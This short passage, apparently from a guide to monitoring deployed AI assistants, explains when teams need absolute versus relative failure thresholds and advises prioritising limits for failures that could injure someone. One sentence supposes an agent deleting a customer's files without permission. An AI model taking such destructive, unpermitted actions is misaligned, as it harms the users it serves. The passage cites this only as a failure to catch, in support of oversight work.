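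An absolute threshold is enough for a failure that needs a response every time it occurs, such as an agent deleting a customer's files without permission. The team may also have no useful baseline for a relative threshold, for example when it launches its first product and has no earlier version to compare it with.

The team needs both kinds of threshold for a system like the example assistant, which has many types of failure, regular updates and some risk of serious harm. If the team can build only one at first, it should set limits for the failures that could injure someone and leave the search for outliers until later.
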